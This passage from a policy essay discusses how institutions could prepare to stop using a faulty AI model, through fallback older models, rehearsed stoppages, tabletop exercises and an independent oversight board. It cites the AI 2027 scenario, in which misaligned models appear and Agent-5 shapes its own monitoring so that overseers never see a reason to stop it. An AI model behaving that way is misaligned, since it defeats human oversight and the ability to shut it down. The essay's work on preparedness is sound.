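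Keeping older models as a fallback costs less than keeping staff. Older models made the slowdown possible in AI 2027, and they limited the damage when Fable 5 went offline in June 2026. One of the shutdown bills would have regulators consider earlier versions as a fallback. An older model is useful in an emergency only if the provider still runs it, it still has security approval, and the office has recently tested its procedures on it. It may also have an earlier form of the newer model's fault. In AI 2027, the older model, Agent-3, was also misaligned, though it was not working against its developers.

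**Rehearsed stoppages** would show whether the other preparations work. The flood office could switch its model off for one day every few months. It would decide 40 claims that day instead of 80, and one caseworker would need about two weeks to decide the other 40. The office would learn which forms no longer exist and which staff have never handled a claim without a summary.

Governments have held AI exercises, but the published ones mostly rehearse decisions about attacks and misuse:

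- In June 2024, more than 50 experts from governments and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, spent four hours on the first federal simulation of an AI security incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior US officials, about a pandemic caused by a virus that AI had helped to design.
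- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet ministers. Criminals were using a fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks on a large scale.

The European exercise comes closest to addressing dependence, because the government backing for FlowGPT would give ministers their own reasons to protect it. But ministers can't learn from a discussion how many claims an office can decide by hand. British departments also test their plans against a set of imagined futures, most recently GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*. A future in which every frontier model is suddenly unavailable would be a natural addition.

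American legislators have paid some attention to the risk that a supplier might cut the military off. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports that the annual defence bill appeared to reject a plan for companies to own a missile defence system and rent it to the Pentagon, which had raised fears that contractors could switch it off. The bill did not change similar arrangements for Maven. Being able to keep Maven running against its supplier's wishes would reduce this risk, but it would not make the military better prepared to switch off a faulty model itself.

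**A separate authority** would address users' reluctance to give up their own tools. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a single national AI project have a board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress to approve or block training new models and expanding their permissions. A monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and the project would plan in advance what to do if it discovered an unacceptable risk. The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 lacked this independence, since it consisted of the company that built Agent-4 and a government that wanted to use Agent-4 to win the race.

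Such a board would also need to judge the evidence without relying on the model under suspicion. In the race ending, Agent-5 designs much of the system that monitors it and makes sure the committee never sees a reason to stop.

The Defense Department's nearest equivalent lacks this independence. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a panel of senior defence leaders who would study the military implications of advanced AI. The bill requiring the panel has since become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The panel's members could order rehearsals and find out which commands could manage without a model, but they lead the organisation that would have to give the model up.
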